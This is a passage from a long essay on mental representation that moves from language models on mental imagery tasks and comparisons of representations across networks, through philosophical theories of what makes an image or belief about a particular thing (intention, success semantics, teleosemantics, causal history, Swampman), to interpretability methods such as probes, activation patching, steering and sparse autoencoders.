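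Most researchers came to side with Kosslyn. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) reopened the dispute by giving language models an imagery task. In one example from the original 1989 task, participants imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Psychologists had assumed people could get the answer only by forming a picture and looking at what it had become.

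McCarty and Morales used 12 items from the original study and wrote 48 new ones, so that most of the answers could not have been in the models' training data. They also tested 100 people, who heard 15 items each and were not allowed to draw. A separate group of 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The final score was the average of their ratings and the researchers' own.

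| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro reliably beat the human average. McCarty and Morales say that o3 did too, but its result (*p* = .0067) misses the threshold of .0028 that they set to correct for multiple comparisons. GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned for longer in words. However, o3 did worse when it had to generate and use images, possibly because the image generator was bad at combining shapes.

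These results show that success on the task is weak evidence that anyone has used a mental picture. The human data also support this conclusion, since the vividness of people's imagery did not predict their scores. The one participant with complete aphantasia came fifth out of 100, although one person's score can't establish much.

The scores don't show that the models used only descriptions. The makers of the best models don't publish how they work, and training on pictures may have given the models ways of handling shape that no text supplied. Even a model trained only on text can develop internal states that match a spatial layout, as McCarty and Morales acknowledge. A model takes in and produces sentences, but the activations in between are long lists of numbers, which could work like a diagram or like a description. To find out which, researchers would need to study the operations the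 model performs on them, for instance whether turning the D through a larger angle involves passing through the angles in between. The scores also don't measure how much content the models and the people shared, since the two may have agreed only on the answer, "umbrella".

### Comparing distances

Comparing contents directly is hard when two systems have no parts in common. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that what a neural state represents depends on its position in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that brains with different numbers of neurons have different spaces, so a position in one cannot match a position in the other. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that we can compare the distances between states instead. They trained networks of different sizes to sort colours and found that the networks arranged the colours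 in similar ways.

In the following invented example, one network has two units and another has three. The numbers in brackets are the units' activations when each network processes a picture of the object.

| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Pot | (10, 2) | (3, 6, 8) |
| Saxophone | (10, 14) | (11, 10, 0) |

No unit in A behaves like any unit in B. For example, A's first unit doesn't distinguish the pot from the saxophone, whereas all of B's units do. But the distances between the objects are exactly the same in A and B.

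| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and pot | 9 | √(3² + 6² + 6²) = 9 |
| Pot and saxophone | 12 | √(8² + 4² + 8²) = 12 |
| Cup and saxophone | √(9² + 12²) = 15 | √(11² + 10² + 2²) = 15 |

In both networks, the cup is closer to the pot than to the saxophone, and by the same amount. Neuroscientists use this idea in *representational similarity analysis*, which can compare a person's brain with a monkey's or with a computer model. They make a table of distances for each system and calculate how well the tables match. Koepke and colleagues use a common version that compares only the order of the distances. On this version, the two networks would still have matched perfectly if B's distances had been 2, 3 and 50.

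### What matching distances leave open

A match in order is weak evidence with only three objects, because their three distances can come in six orders and two unrelated networks would agree about one time in six. Ten objects give 45 distances, which makes a chance match far less likely. But some measures give high scores even to models that have learned nothing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a measure that is 1 for a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random settings scored 0.864. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same reversal for one pair of models, but a measure based on nearest neighbours scored the trained models higher. He suspects that a few very large activations distort CKA.

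Matching distances also don't determine what the states are about. Three villages 9, 12 and 15 kilometres apart would match network A as well as network B does, but A doesn't represent villages. The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson argues in *Anxiety about the internal* that similarity doesn't provide conditions for truth, and that one sample can be a sample of any number of things. A reader of her post replied that similarity can at least make a representation more or less accurate, as a detailed model aeroplane is more accurate than a toy one. But we can judge the model's accuracy only if we already know which aeroplane it represents.

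Finally, the distances might not affect what a system does. Researchers calculate them from outside, and the later parts of the network might not use them. If network B's output depended only on its second unit, the other two units would contribute to the match with A without affecting B's output.

### Do large networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from pictures or from text. If this were true, very different systems would share much more than isolated contents. As evidence, they compared vision and language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that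 a language model placed nearest. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Koepke and colleagues repeated this with much larger collections. The vision model and the language model they compared shared 13.5 per cent of nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs, against about 1 per cent by chance, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million items. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed fairly well in the large collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

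When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, agreement held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits that conclusion less well. Agreement within a single category reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level vision models reached with each other, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for the overall arrangement. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point. Agreement with vision models also stopped rising as language models became more capable, at least when the researchers measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

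Other studies give more support to the idea that physically different states can carry the same content. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a code for meaning that reflects subtle distinctions people make. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks at how models use their states. For each word, the researchers found the direction of change in a model's activations that most increased its tendency to produce that word. The sets of directions from different models mostly matched after a rotation, which preserves all distances. The researchers then took a word's direction from a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model reported in that region, but not elsewhere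 in the image.

This is better evidence than matching distances, because the borrowed direction affected what the model did. But the second model had learned from text as well as pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained only on pictures would have responded the same way. Together, the studies support shared contents at the level of "car" or "cup" much better than they support a single way of representing everything.

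### Moving a state from one model to another

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to move whole activation states between language models by training a small network to translate one model's activations for a question into another's. For three pairs of models, the translation was closest to the right question 45 to 50 per cent of the time when there were 20 to choose from, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. He then inserted the translated state into the second model while it was generating text, and checked whether the text was closer to the original question than to the other 19.

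This worked for only one of the three pairs, and in only 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the state for a different question. The result is weak evidence that activations can carry anything from one model to another, because the 30 trials used just ten questions, the result barely reached statistical significance, and AI systems ran the experiments and drafted the paper under its only author's direction.

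Cárdenas Piepereit says that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its meaning. When he inserted the translated activations for "How many wheels does a standard bicycle have?" into the second model, it wrote about how many legs animals have. But the vehicle changed, since the translated activations were different numbers in a different network. If anything survived, it was probably coarse content, such as the question being about how many parts something has. The example suggests this, though he picked it out afterwards and a few such cases could easily be coincidences.

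### When nothing in particular is the carrier

We have assumed so far that each content has a definite vehicle, but it may not. Suppose that two units in a network always have the same activation, and that the network behaves the same if either fails. If their activation represents the cup, the vehicle could be the left unit, the right unit or the pair. We can't tell which from how the rest of the network responds, because it responds the same way in all three cases. Large networks also re-encode information from layer to layer, so the same content may be present in many places at once. Brains may be similar if, as Figdor argues, different structures in one person can do the same job.

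A content may be real even if it has no definite vehicle. A bank account can contain a hundred pounds although no particular notes in the vault are that hundred pounds. Similarly, the woman might represent a red cup because of the state of her brain as a whole. Her husband could represent the same thing, and nobody would have to match a part of her brain with a part of his. But then there might be no answer to whether her seeing and her picturing have the same vehicle, beyond a description of which neurons took part and how similar their activity was.

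This would make it harder to explain behaviour by content. If the woman believes that the cup is full and that her husband is thirsty, we may want to know which belief made her reach for the cup. That is easier to answer if the two beliefs have separate vehicles, because we could in principle remove one belief and leave the other. Experiments can partly settle how separable contents are. The borrowed direction changed the reported object in only one part of an image, which suggests that some contents in some networks have a vehicle that researchers can find and change.

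## What makes a state about one thing rather than another?

Even if researchers could find the vehicle of the woman's image and change it at will, they could not tell from this which cup she was picturing. The same activity could represent either the cup on her table or a perfect replica. Wittgenstein returned to this problem repeatedly in his later work. *Representation and Intention* (Weber, 1998) quotes one version of his question, "What makes my image of him into an image of him?", and reports that he thought the whole problem of representation lay in it.

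Alan White later put the question in terms of twins. Suppose the woman pictures her friend Peter, who has an identical twin. Her image looks no more like Peter than like his brother, yet she is picturing Peter, so resemblance can't be what makes it an image of Peter. Adding detail doesn't help, since the twin could have the same scar and stand in a similar kitchen. An image also doesn't have to resemble its object. If Peter has grown a beard since she last saw him and his twin has not, her image of a clean-shaven man looks more like the twin, but it is still an image of Peter, though out of date. Wittgenstein makes the same point about portraits in the *Blue Book*. We can call something a bad portrait of Mr N only if it can be of him without looking much like him.

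An image's appearance may not even settle what kind of event it represents. *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures* quotes Pylyshyn's remark, taken from Wittgenstein, that an image of a man walking up a hill may look exactly like one of a man walking backwards down it. Pylyshyn added that if the image were his own, he would know which it was.

Weber distinguishes what a picture shows from its "target", the thing it is meant to be of. A grid of lines might fit the streets of many cities, but it is a map of Manhattan, and can be wrong about Manhattan, because of how people use it. A mental image may also get its reference from a practical attitude, such as the imaginer's intention, her readiness to act on the target, or the purposes of someone who interprets her. The main alternative is that an image is of whatever it came from.

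### The imaginer's intention

White's own answer was that the image is of Peter if she intended it to be. Langland-Hassan (2024), in *Imagining what you intend*, defends a strong version of this view, on which anyone who intends to imagine a thing and acts on the intention does imagine it, barring a brain malfunction or a bout of insanity. If he sets out to imagine the rivers of a distant planet, nobody can correct him by pointing out that his image looks like the Ohio and comes from his memories of it. But someone looking at one twin can't see the other by intending to. Langland-Hassan explains that seeing requires continuing causal contact with its object, while people often imagine things they have never been in contact with.

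Langland-Hassan, in his work on imaginative attitudes, describes how an intention and an image might combine. When Joe imagines the couch he has ordered coming through his front door, the image represents only *a* tan, couch-shaped object passing through *a* rectangular doorway. His intention supplies the rest of the content, that it is *his* couch and *his* door. This also explains how people can imagine a particular thing while getting its features wrong. Avery has only seen misleading pictures of the Arc de Triomphe, in which it looks silver. When he imagines it as silver, he is still imagining the Arc de Triomphe but gets its colour wrong, much as the woman gets Peter's chin wrong.

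The usual objection is that this leads to a regress. The woman's intention to picture Peter must be about Peter and not his twin, or it couldn't settle which of them she pictures. If a second intention makes the first one about Peter, the second must be about Peter too, and so on. So some state must get its reference from something other than a further intention.

Wittgenstein raises a similar worry about signs. An arrow can tell someone to walk the way it points, but people could equally use it to mean the opposite direction. We could add a second arrow to show how to read the first, but someone could misread that one too. Yet Wittgenstein says that intention is the correct answer to his question about the portrait. He avoids the regress by denying that intending is a single state or process in the painter's mind. For example, somebody might have asked for a portrait of N, and the painter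 sat down in front of N, looked at his face and copied it. Many combinations of actions and states of mind can count as intending to paint N, and no hidden act of meaning has to accompany them.

Langland-Hassan concedes that he shifts some of the burden of explaining reference onto thought without images, and he doesn't say how such thought gets its reference. He argues that we need to explain this anyway, so it is better not to need a second explanation for images. That is reasonable, but it means that his account explains only how an image gets its reference from an intention, not where the intention's reference comes from.

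Some images also come to mind without any intention, as when a face distracts someone who is trying to work. Animals and young children may have images but lack the concept of an image, and so have no intention to use one. Langland-Hassan accepts that his account doesn't cover unintended imaginings, and he thinks nobody has offered one that covers them all.

### Readiness to act

Wittgenstein's painter intends to paint N partly by doing things, such as looking at N's face and copying it. Perhaps the woman's state is about a particular thing because of what she is ready to do with it. Matthen gives this kind of account of seeing. He imagines two people thousands of miles apart, each looking at a blue sphere in a dark room. Their visual images are the same, but each sees a different sphere. Matthen attributes the difference to the part of the visual system that guides movements, such as lining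 up your fingers with a pencil as you reach for it. He thinks this part of the system works like the word "that", picking out a particular sphere without describing it.

Matthen also uses this link to explain why what we see seems to be really there, but it is doubtful that the same link can explain both this and reference. If the link requires an actual object, it can't explain why some hallucinations seem just as real. If it doesn't, we still need to know why picking something out should commit anyone to its being a certain way. A man who hopes that his sister will call has picked her out without asserting anything about her. This objection is more serious for Matthen's account of the feeling of presence than for his account of reference, because we can accept that a hallucination of a sphere isn't about any particular sphere.

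A case adapted from Paul Grice is harder for the claim about reference. Suppose the woman is facing a mirror she hasn't noticed. It reflects a red cup off to one side. A replica stands behind the glass, exactly where the reflected cup appears to be. Her hand is ready to reach for the place where the replica is, but she sees the reflected cup, because light from that cup reaches her eyes. So readiness to reach doesn't alone determine which cup she sees.

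Success semantics applies a similar idea to belief. It goes back to Frank Ramsey's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), and J. T. Whyte developed it in *Success Semantics* (1990). Roughly, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it helps to cause succeed. An action succeeds if it satisfies the desire behind it. Suppose one of the woman's beliefs makes her open the left-hand cupboard when she wants the cup, and lock that cupboard when she wants to keep the cup from a visiting child. Provided nothing else goes wrong, both actions will succeed if the cup is in the left-hand cupboard, so she believes that the cup is there.

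The formula is less helpful about *which* cup she has in mind. A replica will do if she only wants something to drink from, but not if she wants the very cup her grandmother gave her. In that case, something must make her desire about that cup. Whyte later suggested, roughly, that a desire is for whatever normally makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to this. But if she couldn't tell the replica from the original, the replica would have the same effects, so the problem of the twins arises for desire too.

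Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics explains content through evolution and learning rather than desires. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies with the nectar's direction and distance, and other bees respond by flying to the corresponding place. This response has helped bees survive only because there was often nectar there. On Millikan's theory, the dance therefore represents that there is nectar at that place. More generally, a state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems that use it to do what they were selected to do. If an experimenter takes the nectar away, the dance still represents that there is nectar there, so it is false.

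Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, agrees that such theories can define error as a kind of malfunction. But he points out that after decades of work, their proponents still struggle to specify exactly what is represented, even in simple cases such as the frog's prey-detecting state. Catching flies helped frogs survive because flies were food, so Millikan can say the state represents food and not just small dark things. It is less clear why it should represent food and not flies.

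Reference to one particular thing needs a further explanation, since it made no difference to the bees' survival which flower the nectar was in. Millikan appeals to people's learned abilities to recognise a thing when they meet it again and to collect information about it. The woman's thought is about Peter if it belongs to an ability she acquired for keeping track of him. If she has met only Peter, this account correctly implies that her thought is about him and not his twin. If she has been meeting both twins for years without realising it, she may have no thought that is definitely about either, which also seems right.

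In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea bases content on what he calls task functions. Producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the system does so robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if the outcome's past consequences help to explain why the system produces it. The explanation may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the fact that the outcome has helped to keep the organism alive. An inner state then represents the condition whose correlation or structural match with the state explains how the system produces the outcome.

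The rats that moved an object with their hippocampal activity fit Shea's theory well. They reached goals in many different places, the rewards reinforced their behavior, and the link between patterns of activity and places explains how they succeeded. Shea could therefore say that the pattern for the far corner represents the far corner. But his theory is about processes below the level of conscious thought, so it doesn't directly establish what a conscious image is of.

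### Images that don't lead to action

Picturing a cup doesn't usually make anyone reach for it. Success semantics defines a state's content by the conditions under which the actions it helps cause succeed, so it seems to imply that an image has no content if it helps cause no action. Theories that explain content by function need to say which use of the image helped people or their ancestors.

One reply is that images inherit their content from perception. If the neurons that help the woman recognise and grasp a cup represent its shape, they may still do so when they become active again in imagery. But this can't explain why she is picturing one cup rather than its replica.

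Another reply appeals to the way images are used later, in planning. Joe pictures his couch fitting through the doorway, so he has it delivered, and when it doesn't fit he has to send it back. His plan's success depended on the size of the couch he ordered, and a similar couch fitting through a similar door in someone else's house would have made no difference. This reply therefore accounts for images of particular things better than the appeal to inheritance does. It still doesn't explain what connects Joe's plan to that couch in the first place, but the obvious answer is that he ordered it and wrote down his address.

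Many images never contribute to a plan. Defenders of functions can say that these images have content because of what images of their kind are for. Millikan points out that the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although hardly any of them do. An idle image of a cup could similarly come from a capacity that people have because it helps them to plan. Defenders of success semantics could appeal to what the woman *would* do if she used the image, but they would then have to say which of the many things she might do with it count towards its content.

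Neil Van Leeuwen questions the assumption that images have no direct influence on action. In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* (2011), he describes seeing a skunk ahead of him while jogging down a street. He visualised it spraying, imagined a path across the street that would keep him out of the spray's range, and ran along that path. The imagined spray had a position and size within the street he saw, and without these he wouldn't have known how far to go. His belief that skunks spray helped cause the image, but he thinks the image, not a further belief about it, guided his movements.

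The example shows that imagery can guide action directly, but it doesn't fit the formula of success semantics neatly. If the image represented that there was spray on the street, his action should have succeeded only if there was spray there. There wasn't any, and he got past the skunk safely. The image is more useful to him if it represents how far the spray *would* reach. Seeing the spray would have had a different content, so a theory that ties content to success may count against the claim that seeing and imagining always share a content.

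Van Leeuwen says that when someone visualises a cousin, their beliefs about the cousin's looks and behaviour help make it possible for the image to be of him. He doesn't claim that action settles which individual an image is of. But we then need to explain what makes those beliefs refer to the cousin, since beliefs about looks and behaviour wouldn't distinguish him from a sufficiently similar twin.

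### The purposes of an interpreter

Other philosophers explain reference by what an interpreter finds useful. Daniel Dennett says that we take "the intentional stance" towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and use this to predict what it will do. On his view, a believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. If the woman is about to ring Peter, an interpreter will predict her behaviour better by supposing that she has Peter in mind rather than his twin. If both interpretations worked equally well for everything she did, Dennett would deny that any deeper fact made one of them correct.

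*Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a drinks machine that goes into the same state whether someone inserts an American quarter or a Panamanian quarter-balboa. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake, because the owners want the machine to detect quarters. If they move it to Panama and use it to detect quarter-balboas, without changing anything inside it, the same state is about quarter-balboas, and accepting a quarter is the mistake.

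Egan also gives interpreters a part in fixing content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), she distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. A theory of vision might describe a mechanism as computing a mathematical function of the light reaching the eye. The mechanism would still compute that function if it were installed in an ear. Describing its output as representing the edge of a cup gives it cognitive content, which Egan treats as a gloss that explains how the computation helps the person to see. A theorist studying how people recognise shapes might describe the woman as representing a red cup, while one studying family memories might describe her as representing her grandmother's cup.

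The regress could arise here too, because an interpreter's purposes are themselves about things. The drinks machine's state is about quarters because its owners want quarters, but nobody owns the woman or built her for a purpose. Pesonen thinks almost anything can represent anything, as long as it is adequate for some purpose of its user. But he warns that although scientists can stipulate what their models represent, a theory of mental representation can't explain content that way.

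Dennett replies that natural selection does for people and frogs what the owners do for the machine, so no mind needs a kind of reference that the machine lacks. His account then raises the same questions about function as Millikan's. Egan can avoid the regress for the mechanisms she discusses, because on her view they work whether or not anyone gives them a gloss. But this doesn't explain what the theorist's own thoughts refer to. It is also hard to believe that what the woman is picturing depends on somebody else's research project, since her image seems to be of Peter before anyone asks about it.

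### Causal history

According to Munro and Strohminger, in *Are We Free to Imagine What We Choose?*, a mental image is by default an image of whatever it derives from in past experience. They compare it to a photograph of Trinity College, Cambridge, which is still of Trinity even if its owner forgets this and starts calling it "King's College". The owner can override this default by using the photograph in a collage of an imaginary town, where it represents a college in that town. Similarly, people can use a mental image of something they have seen to stand for something else.

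Munro and Strohminger support this with an example. A friend showing you round Cambridge points to Trinity and tells you that it is King's. Later you try to imagine King's College on fire, and your image derives from that visit. They think you have imagined Trinity on fire, whatever you intended. They add that if your friend took you back and asked which college you had been imagining, you would be correct to point to Trinity. This last point isn't very strong evidence. You would also point to Trinity if your friend asked you where King's was, so your pointing there may show only that you confused the two colleges, and whether it would be correct is the question in dispute.

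Langland-Hassan replies by changing the example. Sam has seen Trinity under the wrong name but has forgotten doing so. He is sure that he has never seen King's, and he imagines what it would look like on fire, using an image that derives from Trinity. Now it seems clear that he has imagined King's. The image has the same history as before and only Sam's beliefs have changed, so Langland-Hassan concludes that the history wasn't what made it seem that Sam had imagined the wrong college.

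He also uses an analogy to explain what went wrong in the original example. Sally means to sign the contract for her new house with the pen her father gave her, but her husband hands her a similar one by mistake. She still signs the contract, but not with the pen she intended to use. In the same way, he argues, you imagined King's, as you intended, but not with an image that came from seeing King's.

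The pen is a good analogy, but the argument from Sam's beliefs isn't decisive. Munro and Strohminger already allow people to use an image as a stand-in without knowing where it came from. Someone who is sure he has never seen King's is using his image as a stand-in, while someone who thinks he is remembering King's isn't. Beliefs could therefore affect which college a person imagines by affecting whether the default applies, though when it does apply, history would still determine the college.

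An image may be of one thing while the whole act of imagining is about another. If a lecturer shows a photograph of Trinity while warning about the risk of fire at King's, the photograph is of Trinity and the warning is about King's. Perhaps you likewise had an image of Trinity while thinking about King's, which would explain why both answers are tempting. The two sides would then disagree only about which of these we mean by "what you imagined", and that doesn't seem to matter much.

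Causal history can't fully explain what a mental image is about. Langland-Hassan asks us to imagine a yellow pencil writing on white paper. That image probably draws on dozens of pencils we have seen, and it would be odd to say that it is an image of all of them. Munro and Strohminger take no position on images that people build from general knowledge in this way.

A theory that explained all content by causes would have the bigger problem of being unable to explain error. Suppose the woman is in a certain state when she sees a cup, and sometimes when she sees a bowl in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents *a cup or a bowl in poor light*, and she is never mistaken. Pesonen gives this as the usual reason for rejecting purely causal theories. Fodor tried to save them by pointing out that the bowl causes the state only because cups do, and not the other way round.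 Munro and Strohminger don't face the problem in this form, because on their view history settles which college your image is of, and the image can still show its roof in the wrong colour.

### Swampman

Some theories make reference depend on the past and others on what a person can do now. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson described a case on which they disagree. He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by chance the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" leaves the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and greets his friends. Davidson thought that Swampman could not *recognise* the friends, since it had never met them, and that it didn't mean anything by its words.

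Now suppose the lightning makes a duplicate of the woman. The duplicate sits down at the table, looks at the red cup, then shuts her eyes and "pictures Peter". On the view that images refer through their history, she isn't picturing Peter, because nothing in her past connects her with him or with his twin. But light from the cup reached her eyes while they were open, so she can still count as having seen it on a view that requires only present causal contact for seeing. If she pictures the cup a moment later, that image also has a history connecting it to the cup, though a very short one.

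Teleosemantics goes further and implies that her inner states at first represent nothing, even while she looks at the cup, because no process of selection or learning has given them functions. Millikan accepts this. She compares her theory to the chemist's account of water as H₂O, which describes what water actually is and doesn't have to fit every imaginable liquid that looks and tastes the same. Shea's theory is slightly less restrictive. The duplicate has no task functions when she walks out of the swamp, but she can acquire them as she learns from feedback and as her behavior helps keep her alive.

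According to success semantics, what the duplicate's states are about depends mainly on what they would lead her to do, so she can have beliefs about cups straight away. But her dispositions don't favour Peter over his twin, except that she would ring Peter's number. An interpreter could predict her as easily as the original woman, so Dennett should not object to calling her a believer, and Egan's mathematical descriptions would fit her mechanisms just as well. The appeal to intention doesn't settle the case by itself, because we would first have to know whether her intentions are about anyone.

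It seems natural to say that the duplicate sees something red and round, but not that she remembers Peter. If we trust both reactions, history matters more for referring to a particular person than for representing features such as shape and colour, though it is risky to rest much on such a strange case. The twins also fit this view, since Peter and his brother share every visible feature and the woman's past dealings with one of them distinguish him from the other for her.

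### Which cup?

In the simplest case, the woman sees the red cup, then shuts her eyes and pictures it. Nearly every theory allows that her perception and her mental image are about the same cup, but the theories differ on why.

| What fixes reference | Same cup seen and pictured? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes | She sees the cup that is in front of her and means to picture that one |
| Success in action | Yes, though perhaps not that cup as opposed to a replica | Either state could help her to find and use it |
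| Evolved or learned function | Yes, if she can keep track of the cup | Both states belong to her ability to recognise it and learn about it |
| Task functions | Unsettled | The theory covers the processing behind her image, and those processes may track only features |
| An interpreter's purposes | Yes, for most purposes | Treating the two as the same cup makes sense of what she does |
| Causal history | Yes, unless she uses the image to stand for something else | Both states derive from that cup |

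If a woman is picturing a cup with her eyes shut and someone swaps it for a replica, she is still picturing the original, judged by either her intention or the causal history of her image. Success in action may not settle which cup she is picturing, since the replica will hold tea just as well.

The theories give different answers if she has made a mistake. Suppose the cup she sees on the table is her neighbour's, but she takes it for her grandmother's, which is in the attic. She then shuts her eyes and tries to picture her grandmother's cup. If her intention determines what the image is about, she is picturing a different cup from the one she saw, whereas if causal history determines it, she is picturing the neighbour's cup. Her actions fit both answers, because she would reach for the cup on the table, but only out of a desire for her grandmother's. On Millikan's view, she may have confused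 the two cups in thought, so that her thought is not definitely about either.

When someone makes up a cup with a gold rim, no theory should imply that her image refers to an actual cup. Her intention determines only what kind of cup she is picturing.

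## What can be read off the internal states of a neural network?

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network while it processes a picture of a cup, but nobody can record every neuron in the woman's brain while she pictures the cup. Researchers can also change any of the network's numbers and run it again. This makes vehicles easier to find in networks than in brains. It is still hard to say what a vehicle represents, and the main methods for finding out test different things.

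### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. According to Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, it keeps a list of typically about 4,000 numbers at every token. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + what the layer adds

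This running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and token is an *activation*. No layer overwrites it, but a layer can cancel part of it by adding the opposite. After the last layer, the model uses the activation at the final token to give each possible next token a score, or *logit*. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

A vision-language model also accepts pictures. In a common design, a second network turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and the language model processes these lists together with the words. If someone shows the model a picture of the table and asks whether the cup is to the left of the pot, it has activations for the part of the picture that shows the cup and others for the word "cup" in the question.

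### Four instruments

Suppose a model's state at each token is just two numbers, and researchers want to know whether its state at the word "cup" carries information about where the cup is. They show the model many scenes and find that the average state is (1, 2) when the cup is on the left and (4, 6) when it is on the right.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The difference between the two averages is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, so the direction from left to right is **v** = (0.6, 0.8). If **h** is the model's state, the probe's rule could be

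answer "right" if **v** · **h** > 4.7, and "left" otherwise

The two averages score 2.2 and 7.2, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.7. A new state of (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the cup as being on the right. If the probe is usually correct about scenes the researchers didn't use to build it, the state carries information about the cup's position in an easily extracted form, though the model may not use that information.

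*Activation patching* tests whether a state makes a difference. Researchers run the model on one input and save its states. They then run it on a second input, but at one layer and token they replace the state with the saved one:

**h**(second run) ← **h**(first run)

If copying an internal state from the network's run on the first input into its run on the second moves the answer towards the correct answer for the first input, something in that state affects the answer. But the patch replaces all the numbers in the state at once, so it helps identify what mattered only if the two inputs differ in few respects.

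*Steering* is more selective, because it adds a multiple of one direction to the state:

**h** ← **h** + α**v**

With α = 5, the average "left" state (1, 2) becomes (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6), the average "right" state. The model should now answer as if the cup were on the right. If adding a random vector of the same length has much less effect, the direction matters, not just the size of the change. A very large α can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, so researchers also have to watch the size of α.

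For these methods, researchers have to decide beforehand what they are looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries. In the simplified version that Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give in *Same Concept, Different Directions*,

**z** = σ(**W**ᵀ**h**)

**h** ≈ **Wz** = z₁**w**₁ + z₂**w**₂ + …

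Here **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary, and z₁, z₂ and so on are their strengths in this state. The function σ sets nearly all the strengths to zero. Training adjusts **W** to minimize the squared difference between **h** and **Wz**. Researchers call the directions *features* and usually name each one after the inputs that activate it most. The model's later layers may not use these features, so researchers have to test separately whether they do, for instance by steering along a feature's direction or removing it.

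### Present, usable and used

In *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists compare what their fields mean by "representation". They distinguish four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes the information usable, and whether the system actually uses it.

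A state can meet some of these criteria and not others. A rat's brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, even though that information doesn't help the rat find the food. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could identify the object. A state could also carry useful information in a usable format without affecting what the system does.

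Baker and colleagues sort ideas of representation into three levels. At the first, any state that carries information about a thing represents it. Like a purely causal theory of content, this leaves no room for error, so a brain region that responded alike to faces and face-like electrical outlets would never misrepresent either. The second level requires that the information be useful for a task or in a usable format, so if the task is to recognise people, the response to an outlet is a mistake. The third requires that the information actually be used. They don't rank the levels, since different research needs different ones, but they warn against treating evidence that information could be used as evidence that it is used.

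Even how a system actually uses an internal state doesn't settle what that state represents, as the dispute over the frog's prey-detecting state shows. Methods for studying neural networks have the same limitation.

| Instrument | Is the information present? | Does the network use it? | What is the state about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, in an easily readable form | Not shown | The state varies with the property the researchers chose, and perhaps with others |
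| Activation patching | Something relevant to the answer is | Yes | The answer depends on something that differs between the two inputs |
| Steering | Some evidence that it is | The network is sensitive to the direction, if random ones do much less | A label gains support if behaviour changes as it predicts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, as far as the dictionary reproduces the state | Not without a further test | It suggests labels to test |

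### Where things are and what the question asks

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, combined probing, patching and steering on questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The square is the *target*, the object to locate, and the triangle is the landmark, which the study calls the "reference". Swapping the two objects' positions changes the scene and reverses the correct answer. Asking where the triangle is relative to the square also reverses the answer, but changes only how the question describes the two objects.

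These pairs of questions showed that a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model grasps the scene. Some language models scored 50 per cent on artificial scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both questions in a pair right. On real photographs, one vision-language model answered 89 per cent of single questions correctly, but got both answers right in only 78 per cent of pairs with swapped positions.

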